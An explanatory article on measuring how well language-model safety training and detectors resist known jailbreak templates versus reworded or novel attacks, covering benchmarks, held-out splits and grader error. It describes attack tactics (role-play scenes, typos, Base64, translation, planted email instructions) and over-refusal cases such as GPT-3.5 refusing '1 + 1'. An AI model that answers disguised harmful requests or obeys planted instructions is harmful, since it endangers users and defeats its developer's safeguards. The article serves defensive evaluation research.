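# Robustness of language models to fixed attack templates and to new phrasings of the same attacks

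## Attack templates, payloads and what counts as resistance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in reply to a written prompt. Their developers train them to follow users' instructions but to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware. Since late 2022, users have been finding wordings that get around this training. Many of these wordings are reusable, so one person can post the text and others can paste it in with their own requests. Developers collect the wordings and train models and filters on them. Robustness to attack templates is how well such a defence holds against both the collected wordings and attacks that differ from them.

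### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to try to get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of such prompts, describes the typical case, in which the model refuses a dangerous question asked plainly but answers it in detail when it is placed inside a jailbreak.

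In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. The user is usually the victim. Simon Willison's blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) gives the example of an assistant program with access to its owner's mailbox. A stranger sends an email asking for the latest sales figures, and the assistant, which reads the email to summarise it, may treat the request as an order and send the figures. Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

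The analogy with SQL injection is limited because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside the prompt, as David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his warning that the weakness may never be fully mitigated. Training a model to ignore planted instructions can lower the odds that an attack succeeds, but nobody can tell from the model's design which attacks the training will cover.

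Usage of the two terms varies. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. So did a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls a misclassification. He has a good practical reason for keeping the terms separate. A filter trained on jailbreaks may catch a sentimental plea for a dangerous recipe but miss the email about sales figures, because that email resembles an ordinary request. He concedes that the categories overlap, since some chat applications put their safety rules in a prompt and then add the user's text to it, so an injection can also jailbreak them.

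### The template and the payload

Most jailbreaks that circulate have two separable parts, a template, which is the reusable wording, and a payload, which is the specific thing the attacker is after. Suppose a developer has trained a restaurant chain's chatbot never to give out the recipes of the house soups. A customer writes a scene in which an old ship's cook answers everything the galley boy asks, and ends it with the boy asking how to make the leek soup. That question is the payload, and the rest of the scene is the template. Another customer can use the same template to ask about the beetroot soup.

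Prompt injections also divide into a template and a payload. If someone plants a sentence in a newsletter asking the reader's email assistant to send back the reader's soup recipes, the request for recipes is the payload, and any surrounding text that presents it as a command from the assistant's owner is the template.

Each template expresses an underlying idea, called a tactic. The ship's cook template uses role-play, as would many other scenes with other characters.

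Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, write a malicious prompt as e ∥ p, an exploit e joined to a payload p. Their "exploit" is the template. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, use a function, p = T(q), in which the template T takes a harmful query q and returns the finished prompt p. The function is more general because it allows a template to have text on both sides of the query. Kim and colleagues also distinguish fixed templates, where only the query changes, from dynamic ones, where a language model or an automatic procedure produces new wording around each query. Fixed templates make tests easy to reproduce, but the finished prompts are all similar, so a model or filter trained on them may overfit, learning the particular text and little that other attacks have in common.

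Splitting attacks into templates and payloads also makes large test sets easy to build, but their size can mislead. Shen and colleagues put each combination of 55 jailbreak prompts and 390 forbidden questions to the model five times, which gives 107,250 samples. Those samples contain 55 attack wordings, drawn from only 11 families of similar texts.

### How the templates came to be shared

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and people began trading jailbreaks for it almost at once. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most contributors seem to be amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, but 28 accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. The earliest widespread family, known as DAN for "do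 anything now", told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The first DAN prompt in the data was posted on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums about a month later.

The website JailbreakChat ranked jailbreak prompts by user votes. Visitors uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and logged-in users voted each one up or down according to whether it worked. Piet and colleagues, who reconstructed the votes from archived copies, note that the most popular prompt on 9 June 2023 ended in a placeholder for the reader's own request. The site took no new prompts after May 2023 but stayed online into 2024.

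*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) assembled 448 from that site, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. These collections are fixed libraries, meaning that someone gathers the attack prompts once and others reuse them for training or testing. They appeal to developers because the prompts are public, so real attackers have them too, and using them takes no skill. Two teams that test against the same library can also compare results. Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy*, the manual page of a commercial testing tool, still offers 67 templates from 2022 and 2023 as a quick baseline that needs few resources and as a check on whether a model has been trained against common jailbreaks.

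A library of public posts has gaps, however. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, apparently to avoid detection, and Shen and colleagues found that one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The labels can also be poor. Piet and colleagues had to relabel the jailbreaks in Shen's collection by hand before using them.

### Refusal training, adversarial training and detectors

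Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to make a model likely to refuse such requests. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works fairly well on plain requests. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered only 5.3% of Shen and colleagues' plain questions about illegal activity. When they added jailbreak prompts to the same questions, the average rose to 51.7%, and the most effective prompt succeeded every time.

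Adversarial training includes attacks in the training data. The developer gives the model the ship's-cook scene with its soup question and trains it to refuse. For a planted instruction, the developer trains the model to carry on with the user's task. The attacks can come from a fixed library, or the developer can generate them against the model during training. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described this general kind of training when the company launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. In a statement that Willison reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and acknowledged that prompt injection remains an unsolved problem.

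A detector is a separate classifier that flags a prompt or an answer as malicious so that the service can block it, leaving the model itself unchanged. Piet and colleagues define theirs as a function that maps each prompt to 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. The main argument for a separate detector is that an operator can retrain a small classifier far more often than a frontier model. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks.

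### What the tests count

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. The rate depends on how that outcome is defined. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model actually answered the question. If the user asked how to build a botnet and the model only explained what a botnet is, the attack failed. They also measured how often the model answered with no jailbreak at all. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of plain questions about political lobbying, a use that OpenAI's policy forbade, and 89.6% of the same questions inside jailbreaks. Without the baseline, the 89.6% would make the jailbreaks seem highly effective.

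Attackers can try more than once, so some studies report ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are seldom independent, so testers have to measure ASR@k rather than calculate it this way.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. An operator can usually lower one rate by changing the score at which the detector flags an input, but this raises the other. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts and a thousand attacks a day, a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day, ten times the number of attacks. Piet and colleagues therefore ask for an exceptionally low false positive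 rate before anyone deploys a detector.

The corresponding fault in a defended model is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble attacks. The soup chatbot would over-refuse if it declined to help a novelist with a scene set in a ship's galley. In a real case, OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to answer 1 + 1 when Shen and colleagues put the sum inside jailbreak templates that had stopped working.

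### Four kinds of novelty

A claim that the soup chatbot "resists the ship's-cook attack" could refer to any of four situations.

| What has changed since training | What the customer sends |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The ship's-cook scene, ending in the question about leek soup |
| The payload | The same scene, word for word, ending in the question about beetroot soup |
| The wording | A letter in which a retiring innkeeper answers all her successor's questions, including one about leek soup |
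| The tactic | No characters at all: the customer asks for the leek soup in Faroese |

If a test reuses an attack prompt unchanged, a model can pass just by having learned to refuse that exact text. Even then, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same prompt again, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness and the next attempt may succeed.

A model may refuse the beetroot question for at least two reasons. Its training may have tied refusal to the scene, or to secret soups in any setting. This test can't distinguish the two, but others can. A model that refuses because of the scene will also refuse a harmless question placed in it, and has no basis for refusing when the request comes in the innkeeper's letter. The refusals of 1 + 1 suggest that GPT-3.5's defence depended on the templates in this way. Another result from Shen and colleagues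 suggests the same. Between March and November 2023, the average success rate of their main jailbreaks fell from 68.5% to 10.3%, while the rate for plain forbidden questions stayed at about 41%. They suspect an undisclosed safeguard but cannot tell what it was.

Rewording can help the attacker. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the figure for the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%, and a typo is a far smaller change than replacing the cook with an innkeeper. But in prompt injection research summarised by Willison, a change of style that human readers barely notice cut average attack success from 61% to 10%.

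When the tactic changes too, the Faroese question shares only its payload with the training example, and a defence built on role-play scenes may not apply to it. Resistance at one of these levels therefore does not imply resistance at the next. Researchers can express the difference as a generalisation gap, which is the ASR on held-out attacks minus the ASR on attacks of the kind used in training. If the cook's scene succeeds 2% of the time and innkeeper letters 40%, the gap is 38 percentage points. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it later receives. Piet and colleagues' dataset records this shift in jailbreaks over ten months of 2023.

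Attackers can also move between the levels on purpose. A customer who fails with the cook can try the innkeeper, read the reply and revise again. Revising in response to replies makes the attack adaptive. A static test doesn't include this step, because the tester fixed its prompts before the defence existed or without regard to it. Promptfoo advises users of its 67 templates to use other tools for adaptive attacks and for instructions planted in outside material.

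Whether an attack uses a new tactic or just new wording is partly a matter of judgement. For *Don't Listen To Me*, three researchers separately drew up initial categories and patterns of jailbreaks, and the final scheme included a class for those that combine several strategies. If an attack written as an innkeeper's letter were in Faroese, one coder might call it a new tactic and another a mixture of two old ones. A claim that a defence stops "unseen tactics" is therefore unclear unless its developers clearly list the tactics they count as seen.

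## How to test for generalisation instead of recall

Developers who have listed the attacks they trained on can build a test from attacks that are not on the list. The test measures generalisation only if the new attacks really differ from the old ones and still request the forbidden thing, and if the grader judges the model's answers correctly. Mistakes at any of these points are easy to miss, and they often make the defence look stronger than it is.

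### Choosing what to hold out

Holding something out means excluding it from training and using it only in the test. A tester can hold out five things.

| Held out | What the test attacks may still share with training | What a low ASR is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The whole template, word for word | The defence covers new requests in old templates |
| Template | The tactic, and often stock phrases | It covers new wordings of known ideas |
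| Tactic | The kinds of request | It does not depend on the known ideas |
| Dataset | Habits common to both teams of collectors | It does not depend on how one team collected its attacks |
| Time period | Old templates still in circulation | It would have coped with what attackers did next |

The top three rows are ordered from easy to hard. The other two have no fixed place in that order, because a second dataset or a later month can contain anything from exact copies to new tactics. Researchers who study detectors sometimes train on every dataset but one and test on the one left out. Piet and colleagues' ten months of jailbreaks also allow a split by time. In such a split, the tester should date each template by when its family first appeared, since a prompt posted in June may be a January prompt with two words changed.

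A new template should also have a new payload. Suppose the soup chatbot learned to refuse the leek question in the ship's-cook scene, and the tester puts the same question in the innkeeper's letter. A refusal might only show that the model has learned to refuse questions about leek soup.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for filters that a developer updates after seeing a few examples of a new attack. It has six attack strategies and three sets of attacks, one for training and two for testing, each with its own 100 harmful requests. One test set uses the strategies as they appeared in training, and the other uses altered versions. For instance, a strategy that encodes requests uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers in training and Morse in the altered test. Because the requests in both test sets are new, a difference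 in a filter's performance between the two should come mainly from the alteration.

The best defence in the study was a fine-tuned classifier that reads the user's prompt. It was trained on one real example of each strategy and a thousand imitations per strategy written by a language model. On average it cut the ASR by 99.6% on the unaltered strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. The remaining share of the original success rate was therefore sixteen times as large for the altered strategies (6.4% against 0.4%). Peng and colleagues call the altered set "out-of-distribution", but every strategy in it was a variant of one in the training data. The altered set therefore belongs in the table's template row, and the result doesn't show how the classifier would do against a seventh strategy.

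### Removing near-duplicates

Shen and colleagues' 55 jailbreak prompts came from 11 families, an average of five each. If a tester put a random fifth of such a collection in the test set, the chance that a given test prompt had no other prompt from the same family in the training set would be about 0.2⁴, or one in 625. Nearly every "new" attack would be a light edit of an old one. A tester can avoid this by putting each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

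Finding the families requires a measure of how similar two texts are. A simple one is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "How do I make the leek soup" and "how do I make the beetroot soup" share six words out of eight, which gives 0.75. Levenshtein similarity is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Other measures give rare words more weight, or use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that roughly represents its meaning.

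These measures can give very different results. Kim and colleagues used four of them to compare jailbreak templates with versions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had rewritten around particular requests. Their final procedure scored 0.88 on Jaccard similarity and 0.57 on the embedding measure. With a cut-off of 0.8, a typical pair would count as duplicates on Jaccard similarity but not on the embedding measure. Word overlap also misses translations, as the ship's-cook scene in Faroese shares almost no words with the original. It is sensible to use more than one measure and then check the closest pairs across the split by hand.

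### Checking that the meaning survived

Rewording an attack may remove the request for the payload. If the reworded innkeeper's letter only asks which soups sell best in winter, the chatbot can answer without revealing the recipe, and the tester wrongly records a successful defence.

Kim and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to check whether each prompt still contained its request. They had combined 20 templates with 22 harmful requests to make 440 prompts. They showed GPT-4o the finished prompts with the list of all 22 requests and asked which request each prompt contained. It chose correctly 86.59% of the time, where guessing would have scored under 5%. Roughly one prompt in seven had therefore either lost its request or confused GPT-4o, and we can't tell which from the score. GPT-4o had also written the prompts, so it may have recognised its own phrasing where another reader would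 not. The test is also lenient, because a letter about the history of leek soup would still match "leek soup" better than the other 21 options.

Rewriting can also bias the selection of payloads in the test. GPT-4o refused 119 of the rewrites when given a plain instruction. The team revised its instructions until the refusals stopped. A tester who dropped the refused items instead would probably lose the most serious requests first, making the test milder.

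### The gap, the average and the worst case

The tester runs the defended model on held-out attacks and on attacks of the kind used in training, keeping the model version, settings and number of attempts the same. The generalisation gap is the first ASR minus the second. The tester should report both rates beside it, since a model that fails against every attack also has a gap of zero. It also helps to test the model as it was before the defence. For example, the earlier figures of 2% for the cook's scene and 40% for innkeeper letters give a gap of 38 points, whatever the letters' success rate was before training. If that rate was 42%, the training hardly reduced their success, but if it was 95%, the training more than halved it.

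An ASR over many rewordings is normally an average, which can hide a single rewording that works. Suppose a tester writes twenty innkeeper letters, of which nineteen always fail and one always succeeds. The average is 5%, which is the right figure for a customer who picks a letter at random. For a customer who has tried all twenty, or who has found the successful one on a forum, the figure is 100%.

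A tester can define the worst case by the most effective wording for each payload, or by the single wording that works on the most payloads. If each of twenty wordings works on a different one of twenty payloads, an attacker who matches wording to payload always succeeds, while one who reuses a single wording succeeds 5% of the time. Both rates can rise but not fall as the tester adds wordings, so a worst-case rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tried.

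FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, searches for single wordings that work on many harmful requests. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it reports combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. The random attacks alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. It says these two models "did not fail once", but under its definition an attack that worked on 70% of a domain's requests would not count as a failure.

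### What three hundred failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester takes ten templates, puts 30 payloads in each, and sees all 300 attacks fail. The true ASR could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300 the bound is 1.0%, assuming the 300 results are independent. If the defence recognises templates and ignores what is in them, all 30 prompts from one template will have the same result. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and with n = 10 the bound is 26%.

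The truth usually lies between the two. A model that has learned the ship's-cook scene will probably refuse most soups in it, so the results within a template partly repeat one another. They are not perfect copies, because the payload matters too and the model may give away the onion soup while guarding the leek. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for such clusters:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

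Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 attacks give as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 6.6%. The tester can't estimate ρ from these results because all 300 attacks failed, so the value has to come from elsewhere, for example from the undefended model's results on the same prompts.

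Adding payloads helps surprisingly little. With ten templates and ρ at 0.2, even unlimited payloads give only as much information as 50 independent attacks, so adding templates helps more. Kim and colleagues' 440 prompts have the same structure. If a model refused them all, the bound would be 0.7% counting prompts and 14% counting templates. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks per model also overlap, since they share a stock of techniques. All of these bounds assume that the templates are a fair sample of the ones the tester cares about, so testing ten role-play scenes doesn't show how a model handles requests in Faroese, however many payloads are used.

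### Judging the answers

Few teams can read thousands of answers, so most use an automated judge. The crudest kind searches for words common in refusals. Kim and colleagues searched for "sorry", "apologize" and "unable" to find the rewrites that GPT-4o had declined to produce. They had to have people review borderline cases, partly because some templates already contained those words.

Even a perfect refusal detector would measure the wrong thing, because refusing a request and giving a harmless response are different outcomes. Suppose a model is meant to withhold a soup recipe. The response "I'm sorry your grandmother is ill. Start by softening the leeks" gives away the recipe, but a judge that looks for keywords such as "sorry" would count it as a refusal. The same judge would count "Soup is a popular starter" as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, even though it reveals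 nothing about the recipe. One strategy in RapidResponseBench asks the model to attach a warning to a harmful answer instead of withholding it.

A language model can judge the content, but it makes mistakes too. Peng and colleagues treat the verdicts of a single judge, built on Meta's Llama 3, as the truth, so any mistakes it makes pass into their results. The effect of such mistakes is easy to work out. Let A be the true ASR, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. Then:

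measured ASR = sA + f(1 − A)

Suppose a judge correctly counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f). If the true ASR is 40%, the measured ASR is 39%. If the true ASR is 1%, the measured ASR is 5.9%, mostly because the judge counts failed attacks as successes, so strong defences are the hardest to measure.

If the judge is equally accurate on old and new attacks, the gap shrinks a little, here from 39 points to 33. But equal accuracy is a strong assumption. Suppose the held-out attacks draw answers in Faroese, and the judge recognises only half of the recipes in those answers. The measured ASR on those attacks drops from 39% to 23%, the gap falls to 17 points, and the defence seems to generalise better than it does. To detect this, people should grade a random sample of answers from each set without knowing which set each answer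 came from, and the tester should publish s and f for each set.

The definition of success matters as much as the judge. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data company Scale AI, recommends deciding what counts as a violation before testing starts. It also scores the request separately from the answer, so a harmless answer to a dangerous request is recorded differently from a harmless answer to a harmless request, and refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure.

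### Adding harmless prompts

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and a generalisation gap of zero. The tester therefore also needs harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, such as the ship's-cook scene with the boy asking how to scrub a pot.

Peng and colleagues used ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of prompts that people sent to ChatGPT. These show how much a filter would annoy the average user, but few look like jailbreaks, so they are a weak test of whether it blocks harmless uses of a template. The filters also trained on harmless WildChat prompts, and the researchers suspect that this partly explains why the best filter refused so few. If so, its low refusal rate partly reflects recall of harmless prompts.

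### Public benchmarks as test designs

Outsiders can rarely calculate a generalisation gap for a commercial model, because they do not know which attacks its developer trained on. Peng and colleagues could compare old attacks with new ones because they trained the defences themselves. Public benchmarks mostly compare models with each other, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

The simplest design gives every model the same fixed list of prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* used 1,000 human-written prompts and ranked models by the number of seriously harmful answers. The prompts covered many topics and tactics, including fiction and appeals to authority. Scale AI marked the benchmark as deprecated in January 2025. A fixed list makes models easy to compare while it is new, but once its prompts circulate, a good score may mean only that a model has seen them before.

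Scale AI's later benchmark, introduced in *FORTRESS* (2025), also has a fixed list of 1,010 expert-written attacks on topics such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, about half of the attacks are public, and the ranking also uses private prompts in case developers train on the public ones. Each attack is paired with a harmless prompt, and a panel of language models grades the answers against a rubric written for that prompt. The panel can outvote one judge's unusual grading, but it can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Each tested model gets one score for risk and another for over-refusal.

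The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much each model's safety score drops under attack, which it calls the "Resilience Gap". Its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark adds various attack techniques to an ordinary safety test and keeps the same grading rubric. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack. The Resilience Gap differs from the generalisation gap because it compares plain requests with attacks, whether or not those attacks are new to the model. A model that had memorised all of the techniques would therefore have a very small Resilience Gap.

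FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a fixed set of techniques and varies how it combines them. Because the techniques are all public, developers may well have trained on each one, so the leaderboard is a good test of whether a defence can handle familiar techniques in unfamiliar combinations. A model could pass and still be vulnerable to an unpublished technique.

The security company Gray Swan (2026) gets new attacks from the more than 23,000 testers in its jailbreak and prompt-injection contests, which it uses to spot new techniques and build benchmarks. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which opened in December 2026, includes a test of instructions planted in outside content. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks in between 2.3% of cases, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.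 A supply of new attacks should keep such a test from becoming outdated as fast as a fixed list, but scores from different years may not be comparable, since the attacks will have changed as well as the models.

### Severity, and the Frontier Model Forum's framework

A success rate counts every successful jailbreak equally, whether the model produced something harmless or a working cyberattack. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from zero to three.

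Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Capability scope is how many kinds of attack it unlocks. A jailbreak that works for one specific action scores zero, and one that works across at least two unrelated categories without a redesign scores three. For an attacker, a high scope score means the template accepts many payloads. Ease of deployment is how little skill and steering the jailbreak needs. Ease of discovery ranges from techniques that require heavy spending or privileged access to find, to those that anyone can look up. An old template from a public library would get the top score for discovery if it still worked.

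The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits the other scores. The framework does not cover jailbreaks that offer nothing beyond existing tools, however reliably they work. It rates one successful jailbreak at a time, so it cannot replace an ASR, which describes how a defence holds up across many attempts. The framework is also provisional, as the Forum asked for comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026, Kumari reports in *Explained*, and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

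Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, with an example of how the rating depends on the date. In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak is rated severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output scores zero, even though its success rate would be the same on both dates.

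## What a model learns from a fixed set of attacks

A generalisation gap shows that a defence learned something narrower than its developer intended. The cause lies partly in what the training rewards.

### The training objective

Developers who train on a fixed library mostly use supervised fine-tuning. They collect N pairs, each with a prompt xᵢ and the answer yᵢ that the model should give. Some pairs join an attack to a refusal, and others join a harmless prompt to a helpful answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss:

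L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the answer yᵢ given the input xᵢ. An answer with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the listed answers after the listed prompts, and it has no term for the user's intent. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless prompts. In a fixed library, the wording of the templates is often such a feature.

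### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the soup chatbot trains on the first four prompts in this table and could learn either of two rules. Under the cook rule, it refuses any text with a ship's cook in it. Under the recipe rule, it refuses any request for a secret recipe.

| Prompt | In training? | Correct response | Cook rule | Recipe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's-cook scene, leek soup recipe | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
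| Ship's-cook scene, beetroot soup recipe | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Question about opening hours | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Question about which wine suits leek soup | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Innkeeper's letter, leek soup recipe | No | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Ship's-cook scene, how to scrub a pot | No | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

If each rule gives 99% probability to the response it picks, both have a loss of 0.01 on the training prompts. Adding the innkeeper's letter to the training set would raise the cook rule's loss to 0.93 and leave the recipe rule's at 0.01. But a rule that refuses any text with a cook or an innkeeper would fit all five prompts. Adding the pot-scrubbing scene would eliminate that rule too, but a rule that refuses when a cook or an innkeeper appears alongside the word "soup" would still fit. More examples remove more wrong rules,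 but a finite set can't remove them all.

The developer wants the model to give the same refusal however the user presents the request, which *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls invariance. Whether training achieves this depends on which features are easiest to learn from the data. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three unhelpful features in the training sets for prompt-injection defences. Phrases about ignoring instructions are common in the attacks and rare in the harmless texts. Planted instructions tend to come at the end of what the model reads, so the model can learn to recognise them by position. Security tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, also appear too often among the attacks. A model that relies on these cues makes the same mistakes as the cook rule. Detectors can learn similar shortcuts from their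 labels. In one training set that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful".

The answers in the training set can be repetitive too. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many refusals start with the same few. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how this repetition affects a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Earlier work had found that refusal in some models depends largely on one direction in their activations, the lists of numbers they compute as they read and write. Someone who can edit the activations can remove that direction and stop most refusals. Labunets traced the direction in OLMo to the loss on the first token of the refusals, and found evidence that more varied openings make refusal harder to remove. An attacker who edits activations needs control of the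 model itself, so this finding doesn't show that varied openings would stop a jailbreak prompt.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text from a vast range of sources, covers far more than safety training does, so the model has abilities that no refusal example dealt with. A soup chatbot that picked up Faroese in pretraining but saw refusals only in English may understand and answer a question in Faroese that it would refuse in English.

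The other reason is that models have competing objectives. Developers also train them to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, which can conflict with refusing. For example, a harmless-looking instruction about the style of the answer may make a refusal an unlikely continuation.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried attacks based on them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the companies' safety tests. One attack, which dictated the opening words of the answer, succeeded on seven of the requests to GPT-4 (22%). When the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, it succeeded on two (6%), a difference that could be luck. The result was clearer for another attack, which restricted the words the model could use. It succeeded on eight requests, but on none when its instructions were reversed.

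The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The attack worked better on the more capable model, GPT-4, which could read the encoding. It succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of the outcomes were unclear, apparently because the model couldn't understand Base64.

Claude v1.3 seems to have learned something like the cook rule. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play template in the study failed on it, including some that worked well on GPT-4. It also refused a harmless request placed in those templates. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

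*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two-part account "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not well enough understood. Wei and colleagues could confirm the account only indirectly, because they had no access to the companies' training data. The two categories are also so broad that almost any jailbreak fits one of them after the fact. For example, a role-play template gives detailed instructions, which suggests competing objectives, but it may also be unlike anything in the safety data.

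They also argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem by themselves. This is hard to test on commercial models, because developers have changed the safety training and added filters as the models have grown. In 2026, FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak on two leading models, which is compatible with the argument.

### Does the model already know enough to refuse?

A model that answers a disguised request may lack the knowledge to refuse it, or may fail to use knowledge it has. To find out which, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained their own models from base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had only been pretrained. Their larger training set had 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and GPT-4o wrote all the responses. The harmful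 requests were undisguised, so the safety training included none of the jailbreaks used in the test.

The test attacks included the 50 most popular JailbreakChat templates, a role-play in which the model supposedly converses in cipher, requests reworded in the past tense, and persuasive or fictional framings. Meta's detector, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

The version with 8 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to only 3.5% of plain harmful requests, but to 45.5% of those in JailbreakChat templates and 92% of the persuasive ones. These tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Wang and colleagues then randomly sampled up to 128 answers per prompt and scored the best one, so an attack in effect succeeded only if every answer was unsafe. With 64 answers, the success rate fell to 5% for the JailbreakChat templates and 32% for the persuasive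 prompts. They concluded that the model already knew enough about safety, but that refusal training had failed to make it use that knowledge consistently.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Best-of-N sampling needs only one safe answer, the reverse of ASR@k, where one unsafe answer counts as a success for the attacker. A model with only a 5% chance of answering safely on each independent try would still give at least one safe answer in 64 tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). Llama Guard may also pass garbled or off-topic answers, which a model can produce without any knowledge of safety. Repeating the sampling on the base model before refusal training would be a useful control. If its results improved just as much, refusal training would explain little of the improvement.

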